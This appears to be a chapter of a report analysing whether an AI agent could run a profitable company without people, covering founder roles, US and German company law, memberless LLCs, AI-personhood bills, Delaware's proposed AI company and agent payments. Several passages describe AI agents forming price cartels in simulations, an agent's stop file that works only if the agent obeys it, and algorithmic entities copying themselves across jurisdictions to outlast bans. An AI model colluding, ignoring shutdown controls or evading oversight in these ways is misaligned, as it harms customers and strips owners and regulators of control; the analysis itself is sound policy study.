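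With so many attempts, even very rare successes can look common. If one in 100,000 of the companies registered in China in 2025 reached $10 million in annual revenue, there would be 73 of them, enough for a newspaper to profile a different one every week for more than a year.

The survey has some survivorship bias too, because companies that have closed don't answer questions about their revenue. One founder in Beijing guessed that only about 10% of one-person companies survive their first year, according to HK01's *內地｢一人公司｣註冊激增近5成 創業者靠AI寫歌企業估值3000萬*. If that guess is roughly right, the typical attempt at a one-person company does much worse than the survey suggests.

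Low typical revenue isn't a strong argument against either half of Clark's prediction, because a few successes would fulfil it, and Medvi, a very small company, had $401 million in sales in a year. Survivorship bias matters more when explaining why Medvi succeeded. More than 82% of the founders in Honghub's survey pay for AI tools, and most still sell very little, so having AI can't explain why Medvi did so much better. Medvi may have benefited from luck or from the enormous demand for weight-loss drugs, and an agent could benefit from either. But if Medvi succeeded mainly because of Gallagher's judgement, replacing him with an agent would remove that advantage.

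### What the founders still do

**Choosing the product.** Zhang Jinhui leaves the drawing and lighting to an agent and concentrates on the story, style and distribution. Vincent Huguet, who co-founded a platform for freelancers, told the Financial Times that products and marketing made by AI can be mediocre and all alike. This is mostly a limit of the models, and it fits what happened in Luna's shop. The limit may not last, since the agent behind StyleFits found a product that at least some people would pay for. Some founders would still choose the product themselves, because they started their company to make a particular thing.

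A founder in London and their one partner each work with five screens of AI agents, and the founder finds it exhausting to keep checking the agents' output. The need for checking is mainly due to the models' limits, because people would check much less if the agents made fewer mistakes. Yao Zhenguo, who automates accounting for small firms, told Xinhua that AI's tendency to invent things is still one of his biggest problems.

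But owners also differ in what they will hand over to AI. In CNA's *Doing more with fewer people*, the five-person company behind the video platform Toonflow won't use AI for finance, because nobody there could tell whether the results were right. Zhang Pengtao, who runs a video studio alone, used AI to build his own finance software and avoids paying an accountant about $1,200 a month. The two companies could use the same models, so the difference seems to lie in the owners. A better model wouldn't necessarily persuade Toonflow's staff to use AI for finance, because they still couldn't tell that it was better.

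When a business depends on trust, the obstacle to AI is mostly what customers want. Wang Yao, a consultant with more than 100,000 followers on a Chinese social network, told People's Daily that her business turns "trust-based traffic" into money. Her followers presumably want advice from her, and an agent that wrote equally good advice wouldn't have her experiences to talk about. Huguet expects new companies to need persuasive salespeople because AI agents are flooding clients with spam. If so, better models could make human sellers more valuable. Medvi's customers, however, bought through a website without getting to know Gallagher. They needed to trust the medicine, which may be why Medvi's marketing featured fake doctors.

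The owner of a very small firm usually has to take responsibility for it, because courts, regulators and customers want a person they can hold to account and no one else is available. The Beijing founder in HK01's article had to sue an agency that refused him a refund, and he hired a lawyer when someone copied his website. Gallagher had to answer publicly for Medvi's advertising. An AI agent could draft the complaint or the statement, so this part of the owner's role depends only a little on skill.

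There is also a financial reason to keep the last person. Replacing the founder saves at most one salary, far less than replacing 400 employees with software and partners. Medvi made a profit of about $65 million in 2025. If handing control to an agent added one percentage point to the chance of losing a year's profit, the expected cost would be $650,000. Gallagher would need to be very confident in the agent, or very keen to stop working, to take that risk. Handing over control makes more sense for someone with dozens of small businesses and no time to run them, but by Honghub's figures most such businesses would earn very little.

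## Law, banking and liability for a company without people

A founder who wants to hand a business over to an AI agent still has to deal with a bank, a tax office and possibly a court, all of which expect a person somewhere in the company. US law requires a person at fewer points than one might expect, and most of them come during set-up, when all three readings of Clark's prediction allow human involvement.

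### Where a company needs a person

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. An AI model can't do any of these things in its own name. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that robots are legally property, so nobody can sue one. An agent that runs a business therefore has to act through a company or a human owner.

Many small American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, usually don't have to pay its debts, and they set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. The table covers a business from registration to its first lawsuit.

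| Step | What US rules require | Can an agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A filing with the state and a local agent to receive legal papers | Largely, through a filing service |
| Ownership | An LLC's member can be a person or another company | No, an AI can't be a member |
| Directors | Natural persons in a Delaware corporation (section 141(b) of its corporation law), none in an LLC | Yes, in an LLC |
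| Tax number | A named individual as the "responsible party" on IRS Form SS-4 | No |
| Income tax return | The signature of an owner or officer | No |
| Bank account | At least one identified individual who manages the company (31 CFR 1010.230) | No |
| Card payments | Similar identity checks by the payment processor | No |
| Lease | The company's signature, and often the owner's personal guarantee | Sometimes |
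| Staff | A person who inspects each new worker's documents (Form I-9) | No, but it can hire someone |
| Lawsuits | A licensed lawyer in most courts | No, but it can hire one |

The bank account is the hardest of these to avoid. Under the US Treasury's rule, a bank has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Five equal owners would all fall below 25%, but the bank would still have to identify a manager. The founder of an AI-run poster shop can truthfully name herself as that manager, because she can shut the agent down even if she never does. The owner of Running Unattended handled what the site calls "bank-side things an AI legally can't do", and Listen's staff did much the same for StyleFits.

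A company that opens in 2027 and uses the calendar year wouldn't have to file its first annual income tax return until 2028, after Clark's November 2027 deadline.

Employment is less straightforward. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna chose the workers at Andon Market, but Andon Labs formally employs them. Andon guarantees their wages, so they would still be paid if Luna spent all the shop's money. Andon explained that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. According to Petersson, Andon's café in Stockholm has also passed a check by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

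German law requires a person throughout the life of a GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC. Section 6 of the GmbH law allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to be managing director. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) quotes another part of the section, which makes shareholders liable for the damage if they knowingly or through gross negligence let someone unfit to be a director manage the business. A founder serving as managing director could still follow an AI agent's advice on everything, but would probably breach the duty of care by never looking at the agent's decisions.

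### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that an American company could do without a human owner altogether. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that software could already hold bitcoins without a bank account, and so without a bank that verified its identity. What it lacked was a legal form in which to own other things and make contracts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps that would supply one:

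1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to whatever actions a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software doesn't become a legal person. The LLC is the person, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions.

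Almost all the argument is about step 4. Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) objects that an LLC without members stops being an LLC, because New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also thought courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd.

Bayern replies that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes cases in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members. Under a uniform act that several states have based their laws on, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but the operating agreement can change that period. Dissolution only starts the winding up, which can take years, and the LLC exists until the winding up ends.

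The wording of the statutes strongly supports this reply, but a judge might still reject it. Bayern concedes that the clearest provisions for memberless LLCs were meant for "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could let an operating agreement extend the 90-day limit but not abolish it. No court seems to have decided the question.

Bayern suggests alternatives in case step 4 fails. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that nobody can change anything unless 990 of them agree. If 20 of the strangers promise in advance to vote no, at most 980 can ever agree, so the owners can't interfere with the software.

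Bayern also expects any legal challenge to come late. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. A court that declared the LLC invalid would have to decide who gets the house and who gets the gain, and he sees no principle of justice that would help it decide.

Only one state would need to allow companies without people, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. In a 2021 Q&A with Cambridge University Press about his book *Autonomous Organizations*, Shawn Bayern says new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming come close to being safe harbours for his methods of setting up such companies. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes several states that changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely through computer code.

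However, Bayern's company would struggle to open a bank account. No individual manages it, and if a founder who had left told a bank that they still managed it, that lie could be a crime. The company could take payment in cryptocurrency, but few people buy posters that way. An ordinary LLC with a real owner who stays out of the business would have far better access to customers.

### LoPucki's warning

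Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, largely accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. LoPucki calls a company with no human controller an "algorithmic entity" and expects such entities to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest. Software can extort a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it needs the identity a company provides to lease a building, sue a debtor or have goods shipped from Amazon.

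Bayern argued that memberless companies add little danger, since software can already do these things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a collaborator has a conscience and that the government can threaten them with prison. Software is also easier to copy. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities, and an entity copied itself into all ten, an average of one copy would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy would survive is about 65%.

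LoPucki also tested whether a registry would accept a corporation with no board. Bayern had thought that a corporation must have human directors, but LoPucki, like several other scholars, read Delaware's board requirement as a default that the founding document can replace. Delaware granted a charter to his BA 230 Corporation, which had an LLC as its manager instead of a board. This shows that a registry will accept such a filing, but it is much weaker evidence that a court would uphold the arrangement, because a registry doesn't normally examine whether a company's internal rules are valid.

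His complaint that American states don't know who controls the companies they register still holds. Congress passed a law in 2021 that would have made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. That leaves much of the checking to banks.

LoPucki seems right that a company nobody can punish is more dangerous than one with an owner. But Bayern's point about collaborators matters more for Clark's prediction. A legitimate business has little reason to get rid of its human owner, since plenty of people would happily own a profitable company that runs itself.

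### States that deny AI personhood

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from Bayern by enacting laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as preventing any government entity from recognising AI as a legal person. An agent running an LLC that a person owns doesn't need legal personhood, because the LLC already has it, and neither description suggests that the laws would stop this arrangement.

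Two bills would go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI from leading a business or owning property, and would hold the AI's users liable, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists the bill's last action as its referral to a House committee in October 2025. The bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this month unless both chambers pass it first. A Missouri bill would also bar AI from serving as a company's manager or director. A Senate committee heard the bill in March, when the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that its unclear definitions would invite lawsuits, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

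| State | What the law or bill does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI legal personhood | In force |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Also bars AI from business leadership and ownership | In a House committee |
| Missouri | Also bars AI from being a manager or director | Heard in a Senate committee in March 2026 |
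| Kentucky | Denies personhood and any use of AI as a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

In June, The Regulatory Review also listed pending bills in Tennessee, South Carolina and Washington. Some of these legislatures had already finished their regular sessions, so the list may be out of date. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports the Kentucky proposal.

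The sponsors mostly worry that companies will blame their AI for harm it causes. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, said that without it a company might hold its AI responsible for a self-driving car's crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

Even the Ohio and Missouri bills would be easy to get around if they cover only formal positions, because a founder could take the title of manager and let the agent make every decision. A company registered elsewhere might also escape them if courts treated the choice of manager as an internal affair.

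### Clark's remarks and Delaware's proposal

In a March 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Clark how the law should treat agents that nobody owns, such as one that a philanthropist built and then disowned. Clark said he was dodging the question because "I don't have an answer to it." He thought the world was pushing towards agents with some independence or ability to trade, but said independent agents would create a very difficult problem for the legal system. He recalled an old IBM principle that only people, not computers, can be accountable for a decision.

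Cowen suggested that independent agents should have to hold some capital, and that the authorities should hunt down and shut off any that don't. Clark agreed that control over an agent's resources could be part of the answer, as "the ultimate disincentive". But he added that shutting agents down would raise serious ethical issues if their welfare mattered morally.

Delaware is considering something like Cowen's first option. In summer 2026, its officials announced a plan for a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an AIC would need no directors, executives or employees. It would still need one member, a person or another company, to provide enough capital. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* adds that the agent would have to log its activities, and that the member wouldn't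 owe the company's debts unless the member left the company short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law.

An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. At first it could operate only in a supervised trial, usually limited to 24 months, and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The authorities could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

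The University of Pennsylvania law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". His criticism has some merit, because an ordinary LLC already protects its owner from most debts, and the usual LLC rules let that owner follow an AI agent's decisions. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez says Delaware wants to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that the committee's chairman, James Comer, worries that the plan would protect powerful AI companies and their investors.

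Delaware's partner in the plan is Norm AI, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. Fasken reports that every AIC would need guardrails encoded into it before it could operate, so the law could create customers for Norm AI. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company.

The plan is unlikely to affect Clark's prediction much. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November and that the legislature returns in January 2027. Even if the bill passed quickly, an AIC would have only a few months to apply, open and build sales. Under the draft, many of the records that AICs submit to regulators would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. If the exemption covered the agents' logs, outsiders would lose the best evidence of how autonomous these companies were.

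### Who pays when an agent does harm

Contracts are the simplest case. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If Luna orders 1,000 toilet-seat covers by mistake, the business will usually have to pay for them.

A company also usually has to answer for what its agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they would probably reach the same result. A customer with the same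 claim against an AI-run shop that had no money left would probably get nothing, since the shop's owner usually wouldn't have to pay.

Price-fixing is harder, because US antitrust law punishes agreements, and it isn't settled whether two AI agents can make one without their owners. In the closest early case, David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to using software to fix poster prices on Amazon's marketplace. But he and his competitors had agreed on the scheme first, and the software only carried it out.

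The cartels in Andon's simulations formed without any such human agreement. If real shops' agents agreed on a price by email, their companies could hardly deny the agreement and would probably be liable for damages. A criminal case against an owner who didn't know about the agreement would be much harder. LoPucki calls such cases part of an "accountability gap", because prosecutors may be unable to prove that the person who launched the software intended the crime.

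Agents might also keep prices high without agreeing on anything. LoPucki points out that copies of the same software can predict each other's behaviour, so they may be able to cooperate without communicating. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected customers' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each chosen the same pricing software, because the customers hadn't shown that this restrained competition. If thousands of shops ran on one model, their customers might likewise have no remedy.

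### How agents pay

An agent can spend money through a card or account that belongs to its owner, and the simplest way to limit its spending is to keep the balance small. According to the website of Running Unattended's agent, Tally, the owner's emergency stop, a file named STOP, works only because Tally obeys it. The $100 on Tally's prepaid card and the narrow permissions on its accounts are the real limits.

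Newer payment systems record what the user authorised. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the record is a "mandate" that the user signs with a cryptographic key. If the user is present, they sign for a particular basket of goods at a particular price. If they are away, they sign instructions in advance that limit what the agent can buy, such as by setting a maximum price and an expiry date. Shops and banks can check the signature if someone disputes the payment. Stripe, a payment processor, instead gives the agent a token that works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a set time.

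These systems are better suited to a person who sends an agent shopping than to a company that runs itself. If the founder of the poster shop signs for each order the agent places with the printing firm, she is approving the agent's decisions, so the shop meets only the loose reading of Clark's prediction. The shop can still meet the strict reading if she signs one broad mandate during set-up.

But the limits in that mandate would have to be high. A company with $10 million in yearly sales and a 10% profit margin pays out about $24,700 a day. An agent allowed to spend that much could lose more than $170,000 if its owner didn't notice a problem for a week. Cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank's permission, as Bayern pointed out in 2014, but it doesn't make a bad purchase easier to reverse.

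### Which readings the law allows

American law already permits companies that fit the middle and loose readings of the prediction. A person can own an ordinary LLC, sign the forms and let an agent make every operating decision. In Germany, the managing director's duties would push most companies towards the loose reading.

The strict reading is harder to meet but not impossible. A new company could complete the paperwork that needs a human during set-up, then sell online without staff and reach November 2027 before its first annual income tax return was due. An outside lawyer or accountant wouldn't count against it, for the same reason that the printing firm wouldn't. The longer it traded, the more likely its owner would have to answer a bank's question, complete a tax form or respond to a lawsuit. A company with no members might avoid even that, but it would rely on an untested legal theory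 and probably have no bank account.

A human owner therefore removes most of the legal obstacles, as long as the ownership is real. A stranger who lends their name for $500 can't truthfully tell a bank that they manage the company. A real owner can, but an LLC doesn't fully protect them from liability. For example, if the company withholds payroll tax from its workers and the owner knowingly or recklessly lets the agent spend it, the owner may have to pay the tax personally.

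The law gives owners a reason to monitor their agents, and that reason gets stronger as sales grow. An owner with $100 at stake can easily leave the agent alone for 60 days. With sales of $10 million a year, most sensible owners would want to see the accounts and would step in if they looked wrong. Their involvement could mean that the company meets only the loose reading, not the strict one.
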